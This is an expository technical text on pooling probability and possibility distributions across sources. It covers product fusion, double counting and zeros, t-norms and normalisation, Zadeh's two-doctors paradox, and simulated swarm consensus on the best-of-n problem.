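A peer's probability may also not show how much evidence it is based on. In an example from *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians* (Babic, Gaba and colleagues, 2025), Ahmed has seen 30 heads in 100 tosses of a coin and Beatrice has seen 3 heads in 10. Both estimate the probability of heads on the next toss at 0.3. If they saw different tosses, the combined evidence is 33 heads in 110, which also gives 0.3. Applying product fusion to their predictions for the next toss mistakenly gives 0.16. The two sets of tosses are independent given the coin's bias, but not given only the result of the next toss, because both depend on the bias.

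If Ahmed and Beatrice instead start from a flat probability prior and multiply their distributions over the bias, they get Beta(34, 78), the same distribution as someone who saw all 110 tosses. It gives heads a probability of 0.304. Pettigrew and Weisberg write in *Updating on the evidence of others* that this method, product fusion, generally adds the other person's evidence to your own when the opinions are about objective chances.

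### Preserving, diluting and amplifying evidence

Suppose one member of a group receives direct evidence. The group can pool everyone's distributions after that member updates, or pool them first and then update the result on the same evidence. A pooling rule preserves evidence if both orders give the same answer. It dilutes evidence if the evidence has less effect when the member updates before pooling, and amplifies it if the evidence has more effect that way.

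Product fusion gives the same result whether a searcher receives new evidence before or after the two searchers fuse their distributions. Both searchers give hut 1 a probability of 0.6, which is odds of 1.5. A reading that favors hut 1, from a sensor that is right 90% of the time in either state, multiplies the odds by 9. If one searcher receives it before they meet, that searcher's odds rise to 13.5, and product fusion gives 13.5 × 1.5 = 20.25. If they fuse first, the odds are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, and the reading raises them to 20.25. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.77 if the searcher updates first and 0.93 if the two average first, because averaging after the update dilutes the reading.

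When every member has the same exponent w, a reading received before pooling multiplies the pooled odds by 9^w, while the same reading received afterwards multiplies them by 9. With w = 1/2, the reading received before pooling multiplies the odds by only 3. Lee, Lawry and Winfield (2018) prove in *Combining Opinion Pooling and Evidential Updating for Multi-Agent Consensus* that logarithmic pooling with a common exponent dilutes evidence if w is below 1, preserves it if w is 1, and amplifies it if w is above 1.

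Dietrich and List prove that product fusion is the only rule that preserves evidence and is neutral, meaning that it returns a flat probability distribution when every member has one. For two states, neutrality means that a group whose members are all at 1/2 stays there. The proof builds up the members' distributions one at a time:

1. Start with every member at the flat probability distribution. By neutrality, the pooled distribution is flat.
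2. Any distribution p₁ that gives every state a positive probability is what a member with a flat distribution would reach after evidence with a likelihood proportional to p₁. Give the first member this evidence.
3. By preservation, the pooled distribution is the flat distribution updated on the same evidence, which is p₁.
4. Do the same for the second member. The pooled distribution becomes proportional to p₁ × p₂.
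5. Continuing through all n members gives the product of their distributions.

Without neutrality, the result is the same product multiplied by a fixed distribution, which can correct for a prior that is not flat.

Dietrich and List defend preservation by pointing out that without it, someone could influence the group's opinion by choosing whether to give information to one member before the meeting or to everybody afterwards. This argument is persuasive for private information. But a rule that preserves evidence also counts a reading twice if two members have seen it, because each member's update has its full effect. The theorem therefore supports product fusion only for groups in which no two members have seen the same evidence.

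### Pooling in a simulated population

Lee and colleagues simulated a population whose members both observe and pool. There are two hypotheses, and the first, H₁, is true. Each run has these steps:

- 100 agents start with probabilities for H₁ drawn at random from between 0 and 1.
- In each iteration, k randomly selected agents pool their probabilities with exponent w, and all k adopt the result.
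- Each agent also has a small chance per iteration, the evidence rate, of receiving direct evidence for H₁. The agent treats this evidence as 90% reliable, so the agent's odds for H₁ rise ninefold.
- The run ends when 90% of the agents give H₁ a probability above 0.9, or after 10,000 iterations.

They averaged 100 runs for each combination of settings and compared the time to consensus with that of agents who used direct evidence alone. For every pool size and evidence rate, pooling was faster for some range of w, and it helped most when evidence was rare. The best exponent was never above 1, and it equalled 1 only for pools of two with an evidence rate of at least 4%. It fell as pools grew, and rose with the evidence rate before levelling off.

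Pools of about seven agents gave the largest gain at every evidence rate. But with seven agents, the range of w in which pooling beat direct evidence alone was only between 0.1 and 0.3 wide. Lee and colleagues therefore favour smaller pools, which gain less but leave more room for error in choosing w.

The exponent has this effect because k agents with the same odds leave a pool with those odds raised to the power kw. If kw is above 1, pooling moves their probabilities further from 1/2, in whichever direction they already lean. If kw is below 1, pooling moves their probabilities back towards 1/2, and direct evidence has to overcome this effect. Lee and colleagues expected a very high exponent to split the population between the two hypotheses and a very low one to keep it at 1/2.

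A rough calculation shows how this depends on the settings. Suppose all 100 agents have the same probability for H₁, below 1/2. In each iteration, an agent joins a pool with probability k/100 and receives evidence with probability equal to the evidence rate. Pooling multiplies the agent's log odds by kw, and evidence adds log 9 to them. If the probability for H₁ is low enough, pooling moves the average agent towards the false hypothesis faster than evidence moves it back.

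| Pool size k | Exponent w | Evidence rate | Tipping point for the probability of H₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2% | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1 | 4% | 0.01 |
| 7 | 1 | 2% | 0.47 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 2% | 0.17 |

Pools of seven that use plain product fusion risk settling on the wrong answer as soon as the population slightly favours it. With a lower exponent or more frequent evidence, the population can favour the wrong answer more strongly before this risk arises.

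Two features of the set-up affect how the results apply to other groups. First, the agents' starting opinions are random numbers, but product fusion treats them as evidence, so an exponent below 1 would help even if the agents never met twice. Second, the direct evidence always favours the true hypothesis, although the agents allow for a 10% error rate. If a false reading spread through the pools, strong pooling would be more dangerous than it was in these runs.

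### Counting the same evidence again

Agents who pool their beliefs more than once break the independence assumption, even if all their readings are independent. Suppose two searchers both give hut 1 a probability of 1/2, and one of them receives a reading that raises it to 0.9. When they meet, product fusion gives both of them 0.9, which is correct. If they meet again with no new evidence, they multiply odds of 9 by odds of 9 and reach 0.988. A third meeting raises this to 0.9998. If the original reading was wrong, it would take four correct readings to bring just one of them back to 1/2.

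Two searchers can count the same reading twice even the first time they meet. If one searcher passes a reading to a second, who passes it to a third, the first and third count it twice when they meet.

One remedy is to raise each distribution to a power below 1 before multiplying. With two agents and w = 1/2, both have the same odds after the first meeting. Further meetings change nothing, because the geometric average of equal odds is the same odds. However, the first meeting leaves both agents at only 0.75 instead of 0.9. Taking the minimum of two possibility grades, instead of multiplying probabilities, also makes repetition harmless.

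No single exponent works if the evidence overlaps in part. Tammet and colleagues tested two sources who share one observation, which is right with probability 0.8, and also have one private observation each, right with probability 0.75. The best exponent was 0.6, and it still lost 0.044 bits per question. The odds in the three possible cases explain why. In each case the shared observation favours yes:

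| Private observations | Odds each source reports | Correct combined odds | Exponent that would give them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both favour yes | 12 and 12 | 36 | 0.72 |
| One favours yes, one no | 12 and 4/3 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Both favour no | 4/3 and 4/3 | 4/9 | −1.41 |

In the last case both sources give yes a probability of 0.57, but the correct probability is 0.31. The sources share one observation for yes, and each has a different, weaker observation against it. No positive exponent can turn two reports above 1/2 into a result below 1/2, and most of the 0.044 bits come from this case.

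The other remedy is to keep track of the evidence the sources share and divide the product by the probabilities that this evidence supports on its own. This gives the right answer in all three cases. In the last one, for example, 4/3 × 4/3 / 4 = 4/9. The method extends the correction for a common prior, which both sources have also counted.

Babic and colleagues go further and recommend combining the evidence itself, with any overlap subtracted. If Beatrice's ten tosses were among the hundred that Ahmed saw, the group's combined evidence is 30 heads in 100 tosses. But this requires the group to know who saw which tosses. Babic and colleagues acknowledge that a forecaster who receives two analysts' predictions without the evidence behind them cannot apply the method directly. They suggest using it as a standard for judging which combinations are reasonable.

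Keeping a record of which readings have been counted is burdensome in a large population. By a calculation from their starting conditions, Lee and colleagues' agents would need about 175 iterations to reach consensus from direct evidence alone at an evidence rate of 2%. In that time, the 100 agents would receive about 350 readings in total. To avoid all double counting, each agent would have to label every reading and pass on the list of labels at each meeting, whereas product fusion requires only one number.

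### States at zero

A state with probability zero stays at zero under product fusion, whatever probability the other distributions give it. Suppose one searcher has wrongly ruled out hut 1 and gives the three huts probabilities of 0, 0.5 and 0.5, while another has strong evidence for hut 1 and gives 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The fused distribution is 0, 0.5 and 0.5. The second searcher now also rules out hut 1 and will spread the mistake to everyone they meet. Direct evidence cannot correct it either, because Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood of the evidence by a prior of zero. A population can therefore agree on a false state permanently, even if every later reading favours the true one.

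If two agents are certain of different states, every product is zero and the rule gives 0/0. Tammet and colleagues point out that software which returns 1/2 in this case uses its own convention, since the rule doesn't define a result.

Agents who never receive conclusive evidence should never assign a probability of zero, but on a computer, counting the same evidence repeatedly can make them do so. When the two searchers keep meeting after a single reading, each meeting after the first squares their odds. By the sixth meeting, the odds are 9³² to 1. A computer that stores the probability of hut 1 as an ordinary 64-bit number rounds it to exactly 1, which leaves hut 2 with a probability of zero.

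An exponent below 1 can prevent this rounding by slowing or stopping the growth of confidence, but it cannot undo a zero, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. Averaging can undo a zero, since an agent at 0 who averages with one at 0.6 moves to 0.3, but it also dilutes everyone's evidence.

The usual protection is a floor that keeps every probability above some small value. With two states and a floor of one in a million, an agent whose probability for the true state has wrongly fallen to the floor needs seven correct readings to raise it above 1/2, and one more meeting with agents at the floor can lower it again. With a floor of 0.01, three correct readings are enough, but no agent can become more than 99% certain, however much evidence they have.

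## Conflict and repetition when possibility distributions are combined

Two searchers who use possibility grades instead of probabilities also need a rule for combining the grades they share by radio. Most such rules have two parts. An intersection rule turns the two grades for each hut into one. If no hut then has grade 1, a normalisation step raises the grades until one does. Possibility theory does not prescribe a single choice for either part, and the same evidence can bring the searchers close to certainty or return them to complete ignorance, depending on what they choose.

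### Intersection rules

Lawry and colleagues use the standard definition of an intersection rule, or t-norm. It combines two grades x and y into a grade T(x, y) under four conditions:

1. Combining a grade with 1 leaves it unchanged, so T(x, 1) = x.
2. Raising either grade never lowers the result.
3. T(x, y) = T(y, x).
4. With three grades, it does not matter which two the agent combines first.

Conditions 1 and 2 imply that T(x, y) is at most T(x, 1), which is x, and for the same reason it is at most y. No intersection rule can therefore give a result above the minimum of the two grades. For grades of 0.8 and 0.5, the minimum is 0.5 and the product is 0.4. A third rule, which takes the larger of x + y − 1 and zero, gives 0.3.

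Frank's family of rules joins all three through a parameter θ:

T(x, y) = −(1/θ) × ln(1 + (e^(−θx) − 1)(e^(−θy) − 1) / (e^(−θ) − 1)).

As θ approaches 0, the result approaches the product. As θ grows, it rises towards the minimum, and for large negative θ it falls towards the value given by the third rule.

### The same report ten times

Suppose only huts 1 and 2 are left, and a report gives them grades of 1 and 0.5. The grade of hut 2 after several such reports depends heavily on the rule:

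| Reports | Minimum | Frank's rule, θ = 20 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.465 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.385 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.270 | below 10⁻³⁰ |

To derive the figures for Frank's rule, define

g(x) = (1 − e^(−θx)) / (1 − e^(−θ)).

Rearranging Frank's formula gives g(T(x, y)) = g(x) × g(y), so the rule multiplies grades after g has transformed them. With θ = 20, g(0.5) is 0.9999546, and combining ten such reports gives 0.9999546¹⁰, or 0.999546. The denominator of g is almost exactly 1, so the grade x after ten reports satisfies e^(−20x) = 1 − 0.999546 = 0.000454, which gives x = −ln(0.000454)/20 = 0.385.

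On the stretched scale, 0.5 is so close to 1 that multiplying by it changes very little. Under Frank's rule, it would take about 3,200 reports to bring hut 2 down to 0.1, while the product rule gets below 0.1 with four. Stronger reports do accumulate. Ten reports that each leave hut 2 at 0.05 bring it to about 0.0005 under Frank's rule, while the minimum stays at 0.05. So θ acts more like a threshold than a measure of how much the sources overlap, since reports start to add up noticeably only when they leave the rival at a grade of around 1/θ or less.

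A rule is idempotent if combining a grade with itself leaves it unchanged. The minimum is the only idempotent intersection rule. If T is an idempotent intersection rule and x and y are grades with x ≤ y, then x = T(x, x) ≤ T(x, y) ≤ x, so T(x, y) equals x, the minimum of the two grades.

Whether idempotence is desirable depends on where the reports come from. If the ten reports are separate readings with independent errors, each twice as probable with the walker in hut 1 as in hut 2, the relative likelihood of hut 2 is 1/1,024, which is what the product gives. The minimum stays at 0.5 however many readings of this strength are combined, so nine of the ten have no effect. But if all ten reports repeat one reading, 0.5 is correct, and the product overstates the odds in favor of hut 1 by a factor of 512, as product fusion does with probabilities.

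### When nobody knows how the sources overlap

Destercke and Dubois (2011) argue that it is often unrealistic to assume we know how sources depend on each other. They recommend adding no assumption about this and committing to no more than the sources justify. Dubois and colleagues show that, for possibility distributions, this policy leads to combining them by taking their minimum. They consider an agent who knows only the bets that two sources would make, and so cannot treat the sources as distinct bodies of evidence.

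The argument uses the weighted sets that are equivalent to a possibility distribution:

1. The combined belief should be at least as informative as each source's. Each source's weights may therefore move from a set to its subsets, but not to other sets.
2. For any set A, let q(A) be the total weight on sets that contain all of A. This measures how much weight is still uncommitted among the members of A. Moving weights to subsets can never raise it.
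3. So the combined q(A) is at most the smaller of the two sources' values.
4. For nested sets, q(A) is the lowest grade among the members of A. Taking the minimum of the two grades of each state therefore gives exactly the upper limit in step 3, for every A at once.

Dubois and colleagues call the result "hyper-cautious". They note that the argument does not extend to belief functions in general, because without nested sets there may be no single least committed combination. *Evidential Information Fusion on Possibilistic Structure* (2026) later proposes a method intended to cover all belief functions, and also finds that the version that uses the minimum is more cautious than the Bayesian product.

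However, the minimum is not cautious in every case. Suppose the warden reports "hut 1 or hut 2" and the ranger reports "hut 1 or hut 3", and the searcher believes each to degree 0.5. The grades are (1, 1, 0.5) and (1, 0.5, 1). Their minimum is (1, 0.5, 0.5), which gives hut 1 a necessity of 0.5. This is right if the two informants are always informative on the same occasions. If exactly one of them is informative each time, the weights are 0.5 on {s₁, s₂} and 0.5 on {s₁, s₃}, and nothing supports hut 1 by itself. Both combinations respect step 1, but the second commits the searcher to less about hut 1, so "least committed" again depends on the measure, as it did when recovering grades from bets. The minimum protects the searcher against counting one piece of evidence twice, but not against every form of unknown dependence. Changing the intersection rule would not help here, since every such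 rule gives (1, 0.5, 0.5) by condition 1.

### Two ways to restore the top grade

Suppose five reports favour hut 1, each leaving hut 2 at 0.5, and then a sixth, equally strong, favours hut 2. Under the product rule, huts 1 and 2 have grades of 1 and 0.03125 after the first five reports, and 0.5 and 0.03125 after the sixth, so no hut has grade 1 any more. Ratio normalisation, used in the possibilistic version of Bayes' rule, divides both grades by 0.5. Additive normalisation, which Lawry and colleagues use, adds the shortfall of 0.5 to both.

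| Rule | Hut 1 | Hut 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Product, ratio normalisation | 1 | 0.0625 |
| Product, additive normalisation | 1 | 0.531 |
| Frank's rule (θ = 20), additive normalisation | 1 | 0.920 |
| Minimum, either normalisation | 1 | 1 |

Under the minimum, one contrary report restores total ignorance, because the five repeated reports count as only one and the contrary report balances them.

The weights explain the difference between the two normalisations. Before normalisation, the product grades of 0.5 and 0.03125 correspond to weights of 0.469 on {hut 1}, 0.031 on {hut 1, hut 2} and 0.5 on the empty set. Dubois and colleagues interpret the weight on the empty set as the amount of conflict in the evidence. Ratio normalisation discards this weight and scales up the rest, so {hut 1} ends with 0.9375. Additive normalisation turns the conflict into imprecision by moving the weight to {hut 1,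 hut 2}, which ends with 0.531, while {hut 1} keeps 0.469. After additive normalisation, it takes four more reports in favour of hut 1 to return hut 2's grade to roughly its level before the contrary report, compared with one after ratio normalisation.

The amount of conflict depends partly on the intersection rule. *Evidential Information Fusion on Possibilistic Structure* measures conflict as one minus the highest combined grade and proves an ordering of rules by the conflict they produce. For intersection rules, this is because lower combined grades leave a larger shortfall from one. Lawry and colleagues give the example of two agents with grades (1, 0.8, 0.7) and (0.4, 0.9, 1). With θ = 10, the combined grades are 0.4, 0.779 and 0.7, which additive normalisation turns into 0.621, 1 and 0.921. The minimum would give 0.6, 1 and 0.9 after normalisation, and the product 0.68, 1 and 0.98.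 The product therefore gives a vaguer result than the minimum, even though its grades are lower before normalisation.

Additive normalisation also makes states possible again after one source has excluded them. Suppose one searcher has wrongly ruled out hut 1 and grades the huts (0, 1, 1), while another has good evidence for hut 1 and grades them (1, 0.1, 0.1). Both the minimum and the product give (0, 0.1, 0.1). Ratio normalisation turns this into (0, 1, 1), so the first searcher's mistake still excludes hut 1 from the combined result, as a zero does in product fusion. Additive normalisation gives (0.9, 1, 1). If two sources contradict each other completely, ratio normalisation would require dividing by zero, but additive normalisation gives every state grade 1.

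### The order of the evidence

Additive normalisation makes the result depend on when the contrary report arrives. With the same six reports and the product rule, hut 2 ends with these grades:

| Position of the contrary report | Additive normalisation | Ratio normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| First or second | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Third | 0.094 | 0.0625 |
| Fourth | 0.156 | 0.0625 |
| Fifth | 0.281 | 0.0625 |
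| Sixth | 0.531 | 0.0625 |

An early conflict fades because each later report scales down the shortfall that the agent added to hut 2. No later reports follow a conflict at the end, so a single contrary report there would raise hut 2's possibility to 0.5, even after a thousand reports favouring hut 1.

The result of the minimum rule also depends on the order of the reports, whichever normalisation follows it. Hut 2 ends with a possibility of 1 if the contrary report comes last and 0.5 if it comes anywhere else. Holst and Lohweg (2022), in *Designing Possibilistic Information Fusion*, point out that the product with ratio normalisation gives the same result in any order, but that normalising generally makes other intersection rules depend on order.

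In *Iterated revision as prioritized merging*, Delgrande, Dubois and Lang argue that if the world is not changing, an agent has no reason to give recent observations priority and should merge observations according to their reliability instead. The walker stays in one hut throughout, so the searcher can't work out which hut it is from the order in which radio messages arrive.

One repair is to store the grades without normalising them and normalise once at the end. The order then no longer matters, and hut 2 gets 0.531 in all six cases. But the conflict never fades. After 100 reports for hut 1 and 10 for hut 2, the stored grades are 0.001 for hut 1 and practically zero for hut 2, and additive normalisation raises hut 2's grade to 0.999. Ten contrary reports would leave the searcher almost completely ignorant however many reports favoured hut 1. The repair also requires someone to have all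 the stored grades at the end, which is difficult when agents meet in pairs and must act between meetings.

### Zadeh's two doctors

The best-known example of conflict comes from Lotfi Zadeh, who used it against Dempster's rule for combining belief functions. Two doctors examine a patient. One gives meningitis a probability of 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01, while the other gives concussion 0.99 and a tumour 0.01. Each gives the other's main diagnosis zero. Dempster's rule multiplies the weights and discards the conflicting 0.9999, which leaves only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 on the tumour. Rescaling this to 1 makes the tumour certain, although both doctors thought it very unlikely. Product fusion of the two probability distributions is the same calculation.

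Bychkova, Bychkov and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Zadeh's Paradox*, present possibility theory as the solution. They report combined grades of 1 for meningitis, 1 for concussion and 0.01 for a tumour, and attribute them to the minimum rule. But if each doctor gives the other's diagnosis grade 0, these are the results of the maximum. The minimum gives 0, 0 and 0.01, and ratio normalisation then makes the tumour the only possible diagnosis. Possibility theory therefore reproduces the paradox under some of its own rules:

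| Rule | Meningitis | Tumour | Concussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum or product, ratio normalisation | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Minimum, additive normalisation | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Product, additive normalisation | 0.9999 | 1 | 0.9999 |
| Maximum | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |

Additive normalisation avoids false certainty but loses the doctors' agreement that a tumour is unlikely. The pignistic transform, which converts possibility grades into probabilities for betting, would turn the resulting grades of 0.99, 1 and 0.99 into a probability of 0.34 for the tumour. With the grades that the maximum gives, it would be 0.003.

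Holst and Lohweg say the maximum is appropriate when sources are completely inconsistent and nobody knows which is wrong. For partial conflict, they describe an adaptive rule that gives each state the larger of its ratio-normalised grade and its maximum grade capped at 1 − h, where h is the highest combined grade before normalisation. For Zadeh's doctors, this gives 0.99, 1 and 0.99, the same as the minimum with additive normalisation. But for a fourth disease that both doctors exclude, the adaptive rule gives 0, while additive normalisation gives 0.99.

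According to *Zadeh Example*, a worked analysis in a software package's documentation, Rolf Haenni showed in 2005 that the result owes more to how Zadeh modelled the situation than to Dempster's rule. The analysis assumes only that at least one doctor is right, which gives meningitis and concussion a plausibility of 0.99 each and the tumour about 0.02. *DSmT*, which promotes a rival theory of combination, objects that Haenni solved a modified problem rather than Zadeh's own.

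The objection is fair, but the original problem has a defensible answer. If both doctors' zeros are literally correct, the patient has neither meningitis nor concussion, so only a tumour is left. This looks absurd because no doctor could be sure enough to rule out a diagnosis completely. If each doctor gives the other's diagnosis a probability of 0.001 and lowers their own to 0.989, product fusion gives the tumour a probability of about 0.05. If each instead gives possibility grades of 1 to their own diagnosis, 0.01 to the tumour and 0.001 to the other's diagnosis, the product with ratio normalisation gives the tumour 0.1 and the other two diagnoses 1 each. Ratio normalisation can therefore handle this conflict if the doctors admit beforehand that they might be wrong.

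A common precaution is to check the amount of conflict before trusting the result. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* objects that the threshold for accepting a result is somewhat arbitrary. *Imprecise Belief Fusion Facing a DST benchmark problem* (2024) discusses a second pair of doctors for whom Dempster's rule always returns the first doctor's opinion, whatever the amount of conflict. The product with ratio normalisation can also return the first doctor's opinion unchanged. If the first doctor grades three diseases (1, 0.1, 0) and the second grades them (0.2, 0.2, 1), the result is (1, 0.1, 0), because the second doctor's evidence distinguishes only the third disease from the other two, and the first doctor has excluded the third. Additive normalisation gives (1, 0.82, 0.8), where the higher grades for the second and third diseases reflect the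 disagreement.

### Principles for merging

Dubois, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *The basic principles of uncertain information fusion*, set out requirements that should apply whether the sources supply sets, possibility distributions, belief functions or sets of probabilities. In outline, they are:

1. **Unanimity:** a state that every source allows stays possible, and a state that every source excludes stays impossible.
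2. **Monotonicity:** if sources that do not contradict each other become less informative, the result does not become more informative.
3. **Consistency:** consistent inputs give a consistent result, even if they contradict each other.
4. **Optimism:** without information about reliability, assume that as many sources are reliable as their agreement allows.
5. **Fairness:** the result keeps something from each source.
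6. **Vacuous information:** a source that knows nothing has no effect.
7. **Commutativity:** the numbering of the sources does not matter.
8. **Minimal commitment:** among the results that meet the other requirements, choose the least informative.

When sources agree that at least one state is fully possible, the principles favour combining them with the minimum. Optimism requires the result to be at least as informative as each source, and minimal commitment then selects the highest grades that meet this requirement. The product can assign lower grades, so using it requires separate evidence that the sources are independent.

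When sources conflict, each of the simple rules breaks a principle. Additive normalisation violates unanimity when it treats a disease that both doctors excluded as possible. Ratio normalisation violates consistency when the sources contradict each other completely, because it gives no result. With the maximum, a source that has no information erases all the information the others provide.

Dubois, Liu and colleagues show that the principles justify the method of maximal consistent subsets when each source supplies a set of states it has not excluded. Suppose three informants report "hut 1 or hut 2", "hut 2 or hut 3" and "hut 1". They cannot all be right. The first two reports together imply hut 2, and the first and third together imply hut 1. No larger group is consistent, so the method takes the union of these two results, which is "hut 1 or hut 2". The intersection of all three reports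 would be empty, and their union would exclude nothing.

Zadeh's result is also consistent with the principles if the doctors' zeros mean that they have excluded each other's diagnosis. Both doctors can then be right only if the patient has a tumour, and under optimism we assume that they are. If the doctors meant only to name the most plausible disease, they have named different ones, and there is no particular reason to favour the tumour. Dubois, Liu and colleagues stress that the right rule for combining sets depends on which of these meanings the sets have.

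Commutativity applies to sources that the agent merges all at once, so it does not prevent order effects when reports arrive one by one. According to Holst and Lohweg, Dubois and his co-authors consider it useful but not essential for a rule to give the same result however the agent groups the sources. The method of maximal consistent subsets lacks this property.

### Reopening a settled question

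A Bayesian can object that additive normalisation discards evidence. After a thousand independent reports for hut 1, one contrary report should cancel only one of them and the odds should still overwhelmingly favour hut 1, so raising the possibility of hut 2 to 0.5 discards nearly everything the searcher had learned. The usual reply is that sources may be unreliable and a contradiction is a sign that something has gone wrong.

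We can test this reply on the six reports by adding a chance of failure to a probability model. Suppose a sensor is stuck with probability 0.1, in which case it always names the same hut, and that hut is equally likely to be either one. Otherwise, it names the right hut with probability 2/3, independently each time.

If six different sensors sent the six reports, each report is correct with probability 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.65, so it favours the hut it names by 0.65 to 0.35. After five reports for hut 1 and one for hut 2, the relative likelihood of hut 2 is (0.35/0.65)⁴, or 0.084. This is close to the 0.0625 that ratio normalisation gives and far from 0.531. Unreliability weakens every report, including the contrary one, so it does not justify renewed doubt about which hut is correct.

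The answer changes if one sensor sent the first five reports and another sent the sixth. Five identical readings have probability 0.9 × (2/3)⁵ + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.169 if the walker is in hut 1, and 0.9 × (1/3)⁵ + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.054 if the walker is in hut 2. After the contrary reading from the other sensor, the relative likelihood of hut 2 is 0.59. Additive normalisation is now much closer to the correct value, because the five reports may all share one fault. After a thousand identical readings from the first sensor, we could be practically certain that it was stuck, since a working sensor would have indicated the other hut hundreds of times, and the single reading from the second sensor would then outweigh them all.

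So the reply succeeds when the sources that agree could all be wrong for the same reason, but not when they fail independently. Additive normalisation gives the same result in both cases because it uses only the grades. It also matches the shared-fault model only when the contrary report comes last. If that report had come first, the model would still give 0.59, but additive normalisation would give 0.0625.

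## A simulated population that must find the best option

In the best-of-n problem, a population of agents must agree on which of n options has the highest quality, using their own noisy samples and each other's beliefs. Roboticists use it to model robot swarms. In a search for casualties, for example, each option is a location, and its quality is the strength of the signs that someone is there. The problem is a demanding test of any rule for combining beliefs, because the agents meet repeatedly and don't record which readings they have already counted. In work presented in 2019, Lawry and colleagues used it to compare agents who hold possibility distributions with agents who hold probability distributions.

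### The model

There are 100 agents and five options, with qualities 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 4/6 and 5/6. A state is the claim that a particular option is the best. Every agent starts out ignorant, with a flat possibility distribution in one version and a flat probability distribution in the other. Two things happen in each time step:

- Two randomly chosen agents combine their beliefs.
- Every agent picks an option to investigate, at random, according to its current probabilities. Possibilistic agents get these from the pignistic transform. With a fixed probability, called the evidence rate, the agent obtains a reading of the option's quality and updates on it.

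A reading is the true quality plus normally distributed noise. Readings above 1 count as 1, and readings below 0 count as 0.

A possibilistic agent turns a reading r of one option into a grade of 1 for that option and 1 − r for each of the others. It combines these grades with its existing ones using Frank's rule, with θ = 20, and additive normalisation. Possibilistic agents use the same operation to combine their beliefs with each other. A probabilistic agent turns the reading into a probability of r + (1 − r)/5 for the sampled option and (1 − r)/5 for each of the others. It uses product fusion to combine its beliefs both with readings and with those of other agents.

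At an evidence rate of 5%, an agent gets a reading every 20 steps on average and meets another agent every 50 steps. Over a run of 1,500 steps, that makes about 75 readings and 30 meetings. Most of the comparison uses noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. At that noise level, a reading of the best option is lower than a reading of the second best about a third of the time. Lawry and colleagues averaged 100 runs for each setting.

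### Results

Possibilistic agents did better when they met and combined their beliefs as well as sampling evidence. With an evidence rate of 5% and no noise, agents who did both all became certain of the best option, while agents who only sampled were still partly undecided after 1,500 steps. Noise also reduced the accuracy of the agents who only sampled much more.

With noise of 0.3, the possibilistic population did better at evidence rates below about 0.2, and the probabilistic population did better above that. At an evidence rate of 0.05, the difference was in accuracy. Every probabilistic run ended in agreement, but in a significant share of them the agents agreed on a wrong option. The possibilistic runs were far more concentrated on the right option.

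At high evidence rates, the possibilistic and probabilistic populations seem to differ mainly in speed. When Lawry and colleagues extended the runs to 3,500 steps at an evidence rate of 0.5, the possibilistic population reached the same accuracy as the probabilistic one but took about six times as long. Probability looks more accurate at that rate only because the main runs stop at 1,500 steps.

The measures of success are not quite comparable either. Lawry and colleagues plot the average probability of the best option for one population, and its average possibility and necessity for the other. A completely ignorant population already gives the best option possibility 1, whereas necessity starts at 0 and is the stricter test. The curves over time include both measures, but the histogram of final results for individual runs shows only possibility, so a run that ended undecided would look like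 a success. Pignistic probabilities would have put both populations on one scale.

### Quick agreement and reopened questions

Lawry and colleagues write that it is "not entirely clear" why the ranking changes with the evidence rate, but they suggest that it depends on how quickly the population agrees. Under product fusion, the only stable outcome is for everyone to give probability 1 to the same option. Meetings therefore push the population towards agreement on one option, and readings only influence which one. If readings are rare, the population agrees before it has had enough of them to favour the best option.

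Conflict slows this down in the possibilistic population. Additive normalisation turns two conflicting beliefs into a vaguer one, and an agent with a vaguer belief spreads its samples over more options, so the population collects evidence for longer. Conflicts are also more common when readings are frequent, which would explain why the possibilistic agents take so long to settle at high evidence rates.

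The simulations establish the accuracies, the convergence times and how often agents agreed on a wrong option. The explanation that conflict makes beliefs less precise, which leads agents to sample more widely and so become more accurate, is a conjecture. Lawry and colleagues do not report how often agents changed what they sampled. They also did not simulate possibilistic agents that choose options at random, a comparison that would have shown how much the sampling contributes.

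A single meeting shows that the proposed mechanism can work. Suppose one agent is wrongly certain of option 4, the second best, and meets an agent whose only evidence is a reading of 5/6 from option 5. The first agent's grades are 1 for option 4 and 0 elsewhere, and the second's are 1 for option 5 and 1/6 elsewhere. Their intersection gives 1/6 to option 4 and 0 to the rest, and additive normalisation raises these grades to 1 for option 4 and 5/6 for every other option. The pignistic probability of option 4 is now 1/3, so an agent who would have sampled only option 4 will sample another option two times out of three. Product fusion would have left both agents certain of option 4.

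Correct beliefs can also be weakened. If an agent is rightly certain of option 5 and meets another agent with a reading of 4/6 from option 4, its pignistic probability for option 5 drops from 1 to 0.47. The drop is smaller than in the other direction because the weaker option produces weaker readings. Renewed doubt helps the population only because of this asymmetry, which noise reduces.

### What a reading is worth

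The two kinds of evidence seem well matched, because the probabilistic evidence is the pignistic transform of the possibilistic evidence. In the possibilistic evidence, a reading r puts a weight of r on the sampled option and 1 − r on the set of all five. Dividing the second weight equally among the five options gives the probabilities that the probabilistic agents use. If they start from ignorance, the two kinds of agent are equally likely to sample any given option after one reading.

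But the ratios differ. A reading of 5/6 favours the sampled option over each other option by 6 to 1 in possibility and by 26 to 1 in probability. We can compare both figures with what the reading is actually worth to a Bayesian who knows the five qualities and the noise level, but not which option has which quality. This Bayesian compares the likelihood of the reading if the sampled option has quality 5/6 with its average likelihood over the other four qualities. With noise of 0.3, the ratios are:

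| Reading | Possibilistic agents | Probabilistic agents | Informed Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 1.2 | 2 | 0.13 |
| 2/6 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.31 |
| 3/6 | 2 | 6 | 0.66 |
| 4/6 | 3 | 11 | 1.3 |
| 5/6 | 6 | 26 | 2.3 |

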